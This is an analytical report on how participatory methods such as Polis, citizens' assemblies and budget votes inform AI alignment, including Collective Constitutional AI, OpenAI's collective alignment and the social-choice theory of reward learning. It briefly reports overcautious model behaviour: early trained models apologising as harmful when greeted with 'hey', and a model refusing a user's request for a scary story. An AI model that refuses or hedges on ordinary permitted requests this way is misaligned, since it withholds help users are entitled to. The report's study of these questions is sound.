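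The timetable may explain part of this. Members received summaries of the results two days before their fifth weekend, where they had one session of three hours and 50 minutes to take in both the Polis results and the scientists' comments on their drafts. The number of statements was also a problem for voters. People submitted 2,138 on mobility alone, and the average participant cast about 95 votes.

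The assembly's final list of 93 recommendations doesn't show how much the public's votes mattered. Members recommended a duty to make products repairable, which had wide support in Polis. They also recommended lower speed limits and restrictions on advertising for climate-damaging products, although both subjects had divided participants in Polis. Even the agreement on repairability may not be due to the votes, because many of the statements in Polis came from the members' own drafts. The organisers could have isolated the effect of the votes by giving the Polis results to only one of the two working groups on each topic.

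Paice and Rausch also interpret the large number of widely supported statements as a sign that more unites societies than divides them. The data support this only weakly, because Polis's routing in 2022 favoured statements that people agreed with, and in all five conversations the larger opinion group supported climate measures. Paice and Rausch themselves warn that the group sizes are not evidence about Austria as a whole.

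The evaluation of Polis in Austria appeared in August 2022, a month after the country's climate assembly, the Klimarat, delivered its recommendations, which was too early to trace their effect on policy. Griessler and Stack (2025), in *Machen BürgerInnenräte einen Unterschied* ("Do citizens' assemblies make a difference?"), later studied whether assemblies influence policy, but left out the Klimarat because others had already evaluated it extensively. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, calls the national impact of Europe's climate assemblies unimpressive and sees more response from towns and cities.

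### Designers who grade their own systems

Most of the evaluations come from people who built or promoted the system being evaluated. This is at least partly true of the studies of Wieliczka's vote, WeBuildAI and New York's school match. Polis's own maintainers also checked the Austrian conversations for bots.

Results aren't wrong just because a system's designers reported them, and designers are often the only people with the data and the patience to evaluate it. Open records matter more than who does the evaluation, because they let outsiders repeat the work. The few independent checks support the claims for Equal Shares better than those for Polis. Nelissen's results agreed with those of the inventors of Equal Shares, while Moats and Tseng, Gelauff, and the Austrian evaluation all reported problems with Polis.

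### Uses that nobody writes up

Failed or abandoned uses rarely produce a paper. Gelauff explains that no index of Polis conversations exists, partly because anyone can run the software on their own server. Many accounts of individual conversations also appear outside peer-reviewed journals. Gelauff had data on 271 conversations, and at least 94 of them had fewer than 100 voters. The famous cases are therefore a poor guide to what a new convener should expect, and conversations that closed without a public report are missing from the record.

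New Orleans is an exception, because the economists who helped design its school match published the city's reasons for dropping top trading cycles. Those reasons are more useful to other cities than another simulation would be.

### Meeting an axiom as a measure of success

Theorists often count a rule as successful if it satisfies a formal condition. For rules that choose a short list of statements, a popular condition is justified representation, which approval voting failed when it left 300 people with no statement they approved on the list.

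*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) tested a representation condition on answers to ten questions on Remesh. When comments were ranked by engagement, an average of 18 per cent of participants were unrepresented, and adding the condition reduced this to 5 per cent. When the ranking rewarded approval from different groups, the condition reduced the average from 15 to 4 per cent. The reduction varied by question, and on one question the condition made no difference under either ranking.

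The drop is real, but requiring an algorithm to cover more people will nearly always produce one. It is also not settled which condition the algorithm should meet. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) uses three, including a new one that also avoids redundant opinions. A trial like Venkat's can show whether meeting a condition makes a difference that participants notice.

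The same gap exists for citizens' assemblies, which count as representative if they meet their quotas. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) reports experiments in which groups of respondents weighted members' characteristics differently. It is still unclear how people judge a whole panel, or whether taking part in one changes their judgement.

### Better decisions or fairer ones

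None of these studies shows that a budget vote, a Polis conversation or an assembly chosen by lottery led to a better decision than the alternative would have. Defenders of these systems can reply that this is the wrong test, because when people disagree about what a town should spend its money on, there may be no correct answer to compare the result with. Giving each voter an equal share of the budget, or each volunteer a fair chance of a seat, is then the aim itself. On this view, a rerun that shows fewer people left with nothing is direct evidence of success.

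This is a strong defence of a rule for dividing a budget, and the Zurich students' ratings suggest that some voters agree. It's weaker when people already share a goal. The Klimarat wanted Austria to be climate-neutral by 2040, and its scientists assessed how much each draft would cut emissions, whether it was feasible and when it would take effect. A perfectly fair assembly could still have recommended measures that miss the target. Assessments like these could be used to compare the quality of recommendations from different panels or procedures, at least by experts' estimates.

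The defence also requires the procedure to be fair by a standard the people affected accept. LEXIMIN and MaxEntropy are both fair in some sense, but they give the same volunteer very different chances of being selected. Choosing between them requires an argument about which kind of fairness matters, and participants' views are relevant evidence.

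## Using Polis to write a constitution for a language model

Most Polis conversations end in a report that officials can use or ignore, but one in 2023 was used to train a language model. Anthropic worked on it with the Collective Intelligence Project, which had begun running "Alignment Assemblies" on how the public could shape AI (*CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*). The public's rules for a chatbot became the constitution that Huang and colleagues tested against Anthropic's own.

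### Who voted

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. The team depended on the company's demographic categories, so it could not match the sample by race.

To qualify, people had to say they had discussed generative AI or ChatGPT with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. The team added this screen after unscreened participants in pilots wrote off-topic or meaningless statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of a product is a much weaker condition than having recently discussed it and read about it. The screen probably favoured people who follow technology, and matching the sample by age and income does not correct for that.

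The team also changed Polis so that participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. The 1,002 participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes each. The paper gives an average of 34 votes per person, which instead matches the number of votes per submitted statement. Since 275 statements remained after moderation, the average participant judged at most about 14 per cent of the list, close to the 15 per cent that Gelauff found in open-ended Polis conversations.

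The two opinion groups that Polis found have 708 and 386 members in the published figure, a total of 1,094 people instead of 1,002. The likely reason is that the figure shows the raw data, before the team removed invalid participants and comments, according to its caption in the 2023 blog post about the project. DailyAI, a news site, also reported 1,094 participants. The team therefore seems to have dropped 92 people. The paper reprints the group sizes without the caption's warning.

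### What the moderators removed

The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the submitted statements alone, using criteria set in advance. It removed about three quarters of them, compared with about 45 per cent across Gelauff's conversations. It removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful, irrelevant or incomprehensible statements, and reworded others so that it could keep them. For example, it changed "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users".

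One statement the moderators removed was "The AI should report illegal activity". Huang and colleagues explain that a constitution cannot give a model the ability to report anything. That was a reasonable view of a 2023 chatbot that could only write replies. But the statement also expresses an opinion on whether a model should put the law above its user's privacy, and a model that can send messages could act on that opinion. After the moderators removed the statement, it could not enter the constitution no matter how many people agreed with it.

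The moderators did not apply this test consistently. The final constitution includes a principle favoring answers that show improvement and learning from mistakes, but a constitution cannot make the model do this either, because the model does not learn from its conversations. When the researchers asked the finished model whether it could learn new things, it answered that it was designed to learn continuously and became smarter with more data. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution answered that it could not. Including this principle seems to have made the first model less accurate about itself.

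### The effect of the seed statements

The researchers wrote 21 seed statements to show participants what a suitable rule looked like, and based seven of them on ideas in Anthropic's constitution. They thought the seeds were unlikely to have made a material difference, because participants' own statements soon outnumbered them.

The published lists suggest a larger effect. At least nine of the 21 seeds reappear in the final 75 principles, nearly word for word or merged with participants' statements. Five of those nine came from Anthropic's constitution. The blog post gives two examples of public principles that resemble Anthropic's, and one of them, on human rights and protection against discrimination, is a seed that the researchers based on Anthropic's text. Participants did vote for these statements, and they rejected other seeds, including the statement that the model should be obedient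 to the user, but some of the agreement between the public and Anthropic was already in the seeds.

### The cut-off and the merging

The team ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the rates of agreement in the two groups. It then worked down the list until it had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number it had counted in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, just above the median score of 0.70. A statement with equal support in both groups needed roughly 85 per cent agreement in each to pass. One with 90 per cent agreement in one group and 80 per cent in the other would have scored 0.72 and just missed.

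The team set the cut-off because it did not know how the training would work with a constitution much longer or shorter than Anthropic's, and it wanted a fair comparison between the two. But the cut-off is an arbitrary way to decide what the public wants, because the length of the public's list depended on how many ideas Anthropic's employees had put into theirs. Huang and colleagues mention an alternative, keeping every statement and letting those with higher scores influence the training more often, but they did not try it.

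Three people then merged similar statements, working separately and settling their differences by consensus. Ten statements about objectivity became four, and six about harm became three. Without this step, an idea that appears in ten principles would influence training more than an idea that appears in one, which is the problem of clones again.

Merging duplicate statements may hide how much people care about an idea, for example when ten people independently write that a chatbot should be unbiased. In the blog post, the team says that keeping the duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better, and that it is unsure whether it made the right choice. The team left the repetition in Anthropic's constitution, where the word "harmless" appears six times, so the two constitutions differ in emphasis as well as content.

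Merging also produced sentences that no participant had voted on. In the last step, the researchers rewrote every statement to begin "Choose the response that", because Anthropic's method needs instructions for choosing between two answers. A statement that the AI should never control, rule or lead humans became an instruction to choose the response "least likely" to do so. If both answers break the original rule, the model still learns to prefer the milder one.

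### The disagreements left out of the constitution

Some statements were left out of the constitution because few people agreed with them, such as "AI should have emotion". Others were left out because the two groups disagreed. Huang and colleagues give two examples, one putting the common good above individual preferences and the other putting personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. The researchers had written both as seed statements, so they had introduced this point of disagreement themselves.

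Leaving out such statements keeps the constitution acceptable to both groups but doesn't settle the dispute. Users will still ask the model questions where liberty and the common good conflict, and its answers will depend on its other training, which the developer controls. The principles that did pass can also conflict. Under the constitution, answers should be as helpful and as harmless as possible, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

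They also report that participants mostly agreed with one another. Their polarisation index is one minus the gap between the share who agree and the share who disagree, so it is zero when everyone votes the same way and one when the votes split evenly. The median was 0.25, the score a statement gets when 85 per cent agree, 10 per cent disagree and the rest pass. Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation in AI could "potentially transcend partisan divides".

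The data do not support that suggestion very well. The team did not use political party to build its sample, and for privacy reasons it chose not to break down the votes by demographic group. Polis's routing also favoured statements that people agreed with at the time, and many of the statements were so general that they were hard to vote against, such as that a chatbot should be respectful.

### Two constitutions compared

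The public's constitution has 75 principles and Anthropic's has 58. About half the concepts overlap, by the researchers' count. The public's version puts more weight on objectivity, on presenting all sides, and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It also describes behaviour to encourage, rather than behaviour to avoid, more often than Anthropic's does.

Anthropic's list, on the other hand, has four principles about not offending people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures, and the public's list has none. The researchers had included a seed statement about respecting non-Western perspectives, but it does not appear in the public's final list. A constitution that only Americans vote on can easily leave out a concern that matters mainly to users elsewhere.

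### How the two models performed

The team trained two models the size of Claude Instant, a small Anthropic model, changing only the constitution. Early versions apologised for being inappropriate and harmful when a user typed "hey". The team traced this to the training data, which put too much weight on harmlessness, and reduced that weight.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution | Claude Instant 1.2 |
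|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

Paid workers talked to two models at once and chose the reply they preferred, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. The scores are Elo ratings, with Claude Instant 1.2 fixed at zero. The models trained on the public's constitution and on Anthropic's were equally helpful within the margin of error. On harmlessness, the model trained on Anthropic's constitution scored 22 points higher, which means it would win about 53 per cent of direct comparisons. The paper's table labels this score "harmfulness", but the text treats it as harmlessness. The 2023 post reported no significant difference in harmlessness. The 2024 paper calls the gap only just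 significant, but also describes the models as equivalent.

The main result in favour of the public's constitution is that the model trained on it had a lower bias score on all nine social dimensions of a test called BBQ, with especially large reductions for disability and physical appearance. BBQ uses questions that can't be answered from the information given, such as which of two people is bad at something, to check whether the model falls back on a stereotype. The blog post describes the overall reduction in bias as clear but small.

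Huang and colleagues suggest that the principle on accessibility may explain the result for disability. The public's constitution may instead have made the model more willing to withhold judgement, which is the right response to a question with no answer. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also compares only one finished model per constitution, so it can't show how much the scores would vary if the team repeated the training.

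The second explanation fits the results of a test that compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of Americans of different political views. Both models were slightly closer to liberals than to conservatives, but the public's model was 2 to 3 percentage points less similar than the other model to every group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers believe this is because it refused more often to give an opinion. If so, people who vote for an impartial chatbot may well get one whose answers are less like their own.

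### Whether the model follows the public's principles

None of these tests measures whether the model follows its constitution. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for better measures. Their direct evidence is a set of example answers to prompts that two of them wrote, after reading both constitutions, to bring out differences. These examples show that the models can differ, but not how often they do.

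Some of the examples are encouraging. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to take a view. Other examples show that the link between a principle and a model's behaviour can be loose. The public's constitution favours the "least scary" response, and its model refused a user's request for a scary story, although the participants who wanted an AI that isn't scary may not have meant to rule out horror stories.

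The researchers also asked the public's model whether it agreed with one of its own principles, which tells it not to give information unless it is highly confident that the information is valid. The model agreed that accuracy is important but said that withholding information because of low confidence could limit transparency. Huang and colleagues count this as agreement, although the second half of the reply is an objection to the principle.

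The training may have weakened the link between the public's principles and the model's behavior. Anthropic's method starts from a fixed set of prompts, and the team used the same set for both models. It later called this a likely mistake, because some public principles may have had no relevant prompts. If no prompt involves a user with a disability, for example, the principle on accessibility would have little effect. The team also doubts that it could have trained the models without close help from the method's original developers, so an outside group would struggle to repeat the experiment.

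A more basic gap is that the researchers did not ask the original participants whether the model behaved as they had hoped. Paid workers from another company rated the finished models instead.

### Letting the public set goals and experts write rules

In 2023 OpenAI also gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. One team, led by Andrew Konya of Remesh, used group discussions on Remesh's platform to write policies for chatbots. 76 per cent of the American public supported the team's policy on mental health.

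Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, argue that such votes mix people's goals with their predictions about which response will achieve them. Suppose people vote on a chatbot's replies to someone in a health crisis. Nearly all of them want the person to survive, but those without medical training may choose a reply that would make things worse. Konya and colleagues also criticise vague constitutional principles, including one from the public's list that asks for the response with "the most good qualities". Whoever applies that principle, rather than the public, decides what is good.

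Their method separates the two questions. They tested it on three kinds of mental-health prompt, ranging from requests for information to emergencies:

1. About 300 Americans discussed what they wanted to happen, and GPT-4 drafted objectives from the statements with the broadest support.
2. Seven mental-health experts refined the objectives.
3. Another 300 or so Americans voted on them. An objective needed more than 75 per cent support overall and more than 66 per cent in the least favourable group.
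4. The experts wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of prompt and judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective.

A rule's weight w(r) is the share of experts who think it helps minus the share who think it hurts, averaged over the objectives. A language model then grades how well a reply y follows each rule, from −1 to 1, and the reply's score is

score(y) = Σ w(r) · grade(y, r) / Σ w(r), summed over the rules that apply.

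A reply that fully follows a rule weighted 0.6 and fully breaks one weighted 0.2 scores (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8, or 0.5.

Between 96 and 98 per cent of the public supported each set of objectives, and support was at least 92 per cent in every group by age, party, religion and several other traits. The scores also correlated strongly (0.84) with experts' direct ratings of 65 replies.

The high support is less impressive than it sounds, because it is easier to agree on a goal than on how to reach it. Konya and colleagues acknowledge this and regard it as the method's strength. The method works well for a user in crisis, where few people dispute the goal and expertise matters a great deal. It would help much less on abortion or immigration, where people want different outcomes. It also gives the experts a lot of power. The average weight of a rule was only 0.35, so on many points the experts either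 disagreed or expected a rule to make no difference. Konya and colleagues propose using the scores to train models, but report only the test of the scores.

### Public input to the rules that companies use

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, sets out how the company's models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major update that February, and OpenAI said that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had influenced some of the changes.

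A larger exercise followed in August. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained the ranking, whereas Anthropic's participants had voted on principles. A language model then ranked the same replies by following the Model Spec, and OpenAI looked for where the two rankings differed.

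People's rankings agreed with the model's about 80 per cent of the time. If this figure counts pairs of replies placed in the same order, guessing would reach 50 per cent. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI notes that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the ranking model interprets the Model Spec, so the 80 per cent figure may overstate how well the written document matches what people want.

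Asking about actual replies is less vague than Anthropic's exercise, since a participant who dislikes a scary story can say so about a particular story. But someone then has to turn a thousand people's rankings into general rules. OpenAI tried this with a language model that proposed changes and tested them automatically, and with a researcher who read the responses. The researcher noticed preferences that the automated method missed, for example that people would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the proposed rules expressed what they had meant.

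OpenAI made the final decision on every proposal. Its staff weighed the public's preferences against safety policy, practical limits and product plans, and were less likely to accept changes to the highest-ranking rules. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondary summary, reports that OpenAI changed its guidelines on political content but declined or deferred proposals on tailored political messages and erotica. OpenAI had reasons for caution, since someone who likes one persuasive message has not considered what would happen if a campaign sent out millions. But the process gave participants no more power than vTaiwan did. Like Huang and colleagues, OpenAI worked only with widely shared preferences and left disagreements for future research.

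OpenAI said that the accepted changes would appear in the next release of the Model Spec, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment among the company's ways of gathering public feedback. Public input has therefore probably had some influence on a document that guides widely used models, though as one source of advice among several. Anthropic's experiment also had a small effect on its products. The company's 2024 model card for Claude 3 describes a new principle on respect for disability rights that came from the public's constitution. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long prose constitution written mainly by its own staff.

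## What changes when the combined input trains a model

In Aarau's 2023 budget vote, residents chose among 33 listed projects, and the city paid for the winners. Nobody had to guess what residents would have thought of unlisted projects, but a developer who trains a language model on people's judgements must constantly make such guesses, because users type prompts that no annotator saw and the model could answer each one in countless ways.

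### Predicting judgements that nobody gave

Halpern and colleagues list three ways a reward model has to generalize from its data: to answers the annotators did not compare, to new prompts, and to everyone who uses the model. Most civic systems face only the last problem. A citizens' assembly, for example, represents a whole population but decides the same question its members discussed. The WeBuildAI voting models were closer to a reward model because they had to rank recipients that the people they represented had never judged. They had only eight factors to consider, yet they disagreed with those people on about one in six new questions.

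Qiu has calculated how much input is enough when every question has two possible answers. Take the share of people's judgements that the trained system matches in the sample, and the share it would match in the whole population. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, these differ by no more than ε if the number of sampled judgements is at least

(c/ε²) · V · (log V + log 1/ε + log 1/δ),

where c is a constant and V measures how many different behaviours the system could end up with. Formally, V is the largest number of questions on which the system could produce every possible combination of answers. A system that can only be blunt on every question or gentle on every question has V = 1. A language model can be blunt on one subject and gentle on the next, so its V is enormous. Halving the permitted error takes slightly more than four times as many judgements.

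The theorem assumes that people are drawn at random from the population, and questions at random from all those that matter, with important questions more likely to be drawn. Organisers of citizens' assemblies work hard to choose people this way. Developers also need to choose questions this way, and their data may not meet that condition. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) points out that Anthropic let its crowdworkers talk to the model about anything they liked, so the workers' interests determined which subjects the data covered. Letting residents propose projects or write Polis statements is the nearest civic counterpart to choosing the prompts, and developers could copy that.

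Even a sample that meets both conditions guarantees only that the model will match people's judgements well on average. The model could still be badly wrong on a rare subject that matters a great deal to a few users.

### Why the scores follow the Borda rule

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that, under idealised conditions, standard reward learning ranks answers as the Borda rule would. Halpern and colleagues trace the main equation of reward learning to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking the players in a tournament.

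The idealised conditions are that the developer knows, for every pair of answers to a prompt, what share of annotators prefers each, and that the reward model can give every answer any score at all. The proof then takes three steps:

1. An answer's actual win rate is the average share of annotators who prefer it to another answer. This is its Borda score on a different scale.
2. The fitted scores imply a predicted win rate for each answer. If the prediction for an answer is too low, raising its score improves the fit, and if it is too high, lowering the score does. At the best fit, the predicted and actual win rates are therefore equal for every answer.
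3. All answers face the same opponents, if each one also counts as tying with itself. An answer with a higher score therefore has a higher predicted win rate, so the scores and the Borda scores put the answers in the same order.

Suppose the 23 voters from the start of this report are annotators. C wins 25 of its 46 comparisons, B wins 24 and A wins 20. The best-fitting scores are about 0.12 for C, 0.06 for B and −0.17 for A. These scores imply that 51 per cent of annotators prefer C to B, but 57 per cent (13 of 23) prefer B to C. The majority preferences form a cycle, which no set of scores with one score per option can reproduce.

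The Borda rule rewards broad acceptability more than strong support, so a compromise answer can beat one that a narrow majority strongly prefers. Critics complain that it favours bland answers. WeBuildAI chose the rule openly and gave reasons, whereas developers of language models got it as a by-product of a statistical method.

They can also change the rule without noticing, through a step that looks like data cleaning. Many record only which answer the majority preferred in each pair and discard the size of the majority. Halpern and colleagues explain that this replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each option wins. In the 23-voter example, each answer wins one contest, so the change turns a win for C into a three-way tie.

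Actual reward models do not meet the second condition, because they calculate every score from the same parameters. Improving the fit on one comparison shifts the scores of other answers too. In an extreme case, a reward model might have only the length of an answer as its input. If annotators usually like longer answers, it will score a long wrong answer above a short correct one, even if every annotator preferred the short one. Halpern and colleagues prove that a more realistic model, which multiplies many features of an answer by learned weights, can also overrule a unanimous preference, which no standard voting rule does.

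### Near-identical answers change the ranking

Borda's weakness to clones matters more for chatbots than for budgets. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Three people rank blue first, then red, then green. The other two rank red first, then green, then blue. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although three of the five like blue best. Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two. Red and green are clones because everyone ranks green directly after red, and including green adds five points to red's score but only three to blue's.

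A clone can also help an unrelated answer. Procaccia and colleagues imagine three groups of annotators. Forty per cent rank the answers a, b, c from best to worst, 30 per cent rank them c, a, b, and 30 per cent rank them b, c, a. When comparing two answers, annotators sometimes choose the one they like less, but they choose the one they prefer at least 90 per cent of the time. For each answer, the table adds up the share of annotators who prefer it in each comparison, counting one half when it is compared with itself.

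| Answer | Share who prefer it to c | Total for a, b and c | Total after adding a copy of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 45% | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 64% | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 50% | 1.41 | 1.91 |

The copy gives the developer no new information about what people want, but it moves b from second place to first because it adds another easy opponent for b and another difficult one for a.

Cities merge similar projects by hand before a vote, and developers can do the same with exact copies of an answer. Reworded versions are harder to merge, because someone has to decide when two wordings count as the same answer. The number of versions in the data depends on how the developer sampled the answers, which has little to do with what annotators prefer.

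Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that have close neighbours. Their method places answers in a space where similar texts are close together, and each answer's weight is the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other answer. In their illustration, three answers are at three corners of a square, and one of them has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-copy beside it gives the pair a combined weight of 0.42, and the other two answers lose only a little weight.

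The researchers tested the method on descriptions of Paris written by a small OpenAI model, which also simulated three kinds of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard reward learning scored the romantic descriptions highest, but after the researchers added near-copies, it scored the descriptions of art highest. The weighted method gave similar scores with and without the near-copies.

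The test shows that clones can reverse a ranking, but Procaccia and colleagues say it does not show how often this happens. They expect ordinary answers to such a prompt to be less sharply divided into types. The annotators were simulated, and the experiment stopped at the reward model. The method also needs a measure of similarity, so developers still have to decide when two answers are the same.

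### From the scores to the model's behaviour

A reward model never talks to users. How strongly the developer trains the language model against the scores affects its behaviour as much as the scores themselves do. In the idealised case, the trained model gives answer y to a prompt with a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(β · r(y)),

where π₀(y) is the probability before this training, r(y) is the score and β is the strength of the training. Suppose that 55 per cent of annotators prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one and that the model can give only these two. The best-fitting scores are 0.2 apart. The table shows how often the trained model is blunt.

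| Strength β | If it was blunt half the time before | If it was blunt 1 per cent of the time before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 88% | 7% |
| 30 | 99.8% | 81% |

All six results come from the same annotators and the same reward model. With the weakest training, a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer happens to match the annotators' preferences. With the strongest training, the model almost never gives the gentle answer that 45 per cent of annotators prefer. Researchers call this narrowing preference collapse.

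A budget vote has no training step after the votes are combined, so the reruns that show Equal Shares leaving fewer voters with nothing describe the final outcome. A developer who wanted a proportional model would have to measure the model's answers, not the reward model's ranking.

### When disagreement is a mistake

Much of the feedback that companies collect to train models concerns facts or safety, where one answer is better whatever people think. An annotator who prefers the wrong dose of a medicine is making an error, unlike someone who wants a playground instead of a bus shelter.

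For such questions, treating disagreement as noise is reasonable. If each annotator is right 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote among three is right 78 per cent of the time, and a majority vote among eleven is right 92 per cent of the time. Conitzer and colleagues point to a large literature on voting to settle questions of fact. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if annotators differ only by random errors that follow the same pattern for every answer, the standard reward learning method ranks the answers by their average value. But the guarantee fails if many annotators share the same misconception.

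Proportionality is attractive in a city budget, but it would do harm when a model answers questions of fact. If one annotator in ten prefers the wrong dose of a drug, a proportional model could recommend that dose in one conversation out of ten. Before borrowing a proportional rule, a developer has to separate questions on which people have different values from questions on which some of them are wrong. Citizens' assemblies hear from experts for a similar reason, and Konya and colleagues had the public set goals and experts write the rules.

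Data that mixes different standards of judgement can also make a model less safe. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model receives no information about which standard applied to a comparison. The researchers measured how often each reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot, and how often it agreed with raters about which of two ordinary replies was more helpful.

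| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model learns a range of possible scores for each answer. The cautious version uses a score near the bottom of that range, so an answer that some raters would strongly reject does badly even if others love it. This resembles Remesh's method of scoring a statement by its support in the group that likes it least. Compared with the standard model trained on the same data, the cautious version roughly halved the preference for harmful replies and lost two percentage points on helpfulness. The gain came from using the low score, because the distributional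 model without that step did worse than the standard model.

The width of the ranges also shows that the data mixes standards. In one version of the model, the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the two combined. A developer could use this to find subjects on which raters apply different criteria, but not to tell whether the cause was a difference in values, an unclear instruction or a common mistake. The tests compared only reward models, so they show what a chatbot trained with those models would be rewarded for, not what it would do.

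### What a comparison leaves out

A choice between two answers does not show how much the choice matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school pupils on applying to university. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users then have a little less irrelevant text to read, but poorer pupils may miss the information they need to afford university.

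More data of the same kind won't solve the problem. Everyone in one population might mildly prefer answer b to answer a and pick it two times out of three. In another, half the people might care enormously about b and always pick it, while the other half mildly prefer a and pick b one time in three. In both cases, b wins two-thirds of the comparisons, so a developer who sees only the totals can't tell them apart. Procaccia and colleagues use a pair of populations like these to prove that any algorithm working from such data can be arbitrarily far from people's average valuation.

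Aarau's ballot let voters show how much they cared by dividing ten points among projects. That lesson seems to transfer to model training because it concerns what to ask people, not how to count their answers. Halpern and colleagues describe research showing that asking each annotator for two comparisons instead of one can reveal the mix of opinions in a population under certain conditions. How long annotators take to decide may also indicate how strongly they feel. The risk of counting intensity is that it gives more influence to people with extreme views.

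### Residents and annotators

People who vote on a town's budget live with the result. They can visit a playground that won funding, ask why another project lost and, in a city like Warsaw, vote again. The annotators who compare a chatbot's answers are often contractors, as they were for InstructGPT, and they judge answers that other people will read. They cannot look up what their judgements achieved, and nobody can tell them how a single comparison changed the chatbot.

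Annotators are also unlikely to know the rule that combines their input. Siththaranjan and colleagues published their proof about RLHF in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out, so even the developers of early chatbots may not have known they were using something like the Borda rule.

This limits what the civic evidence can show about acceptance. The Zurich students rated Equal Shares as fairer after reading how it worked, and the Pittsburgh participants trusted an algorithm they had helped to build. Both findings depend on people knowing the procedure and seeing its results. A company that trained its model with a proportional rule without telling anyone could not expect the same response. On the other hand, an annotator who won't live with the result has less reason to vote tactically than a Boston parent had, though a group that wanted to influence a model would have plenty of reason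 to do so.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that the people affected by a model could elect their own evaluators by a proportional rule, or delegate their say to someone they trust, who could delegate it further. Small children and animals would need people to speak for them. Evaluators chosen this way would be more accountable than hired contractors, but the people who chose them would still need a way to judge the finished model. A developer could report regularly on how the model handles disputed questions and ask the same people again, as cities do when they repeat a vote.

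### Training with other rules

Unlike a city, a language model answers the same question many times and can give different answers. A voting rule can therefore return a probability for each answer instead of one winner. Researchers have proposed two such rules for training.

A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the answers so that, if one answer is drawn from it and another from any rival lottery, on average at least as many people prefer the first answer as prefer the second. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it. If majorities form a cycle, the lottery spreads the probability over the answers in the cycle. In the 23-voter example, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margin is 3 votes between B and C, 7 between A and C, and 1 between A and B, so A gets a probability of 3/11, B gets 7/11 and C gets 1/11.

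A random dictatorship picks one person at random and gives that person's favourite answer, so each answer appears in proportion to how many people rank it first. Despite the name, everyone has equal influence.

| Rule | 23 voters | Five people on colours |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | C always | Red always |
| Maximal lottery | A 27%, B 64%, C 9% | Blue always |
| Random dictatorship | A 35%, B 39%, C 26% | Blue 60%, red 40% |

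Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that an existing training method called Nash learning produces maximal lotteries in theory. The method trains a language model, without a reward model, to produce answers that people prefer to those of any rival model, usually by having it compete against versions of itself. In their controlled experiments, models trained this way did better than models trained by standard RLHF at following majority preferences, handling cycles in those preferences and ignoring irrelevant options.

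A maximal lottery can also give a better theoretical guarantee of satisfaction than standard reward learning. Comparisons don't show how strongly people prefer one answer to another, so any rule based on them can miss the answer that would please people most on average. Halpern and colleagues report that when annotators reliably choose the answer they value more, the worst possible shortfall under standard reward learning is at least twice that of a maximal lottery. No rule that uses one comparison per annotator can guarantee a smaller shortfall than the lottery.

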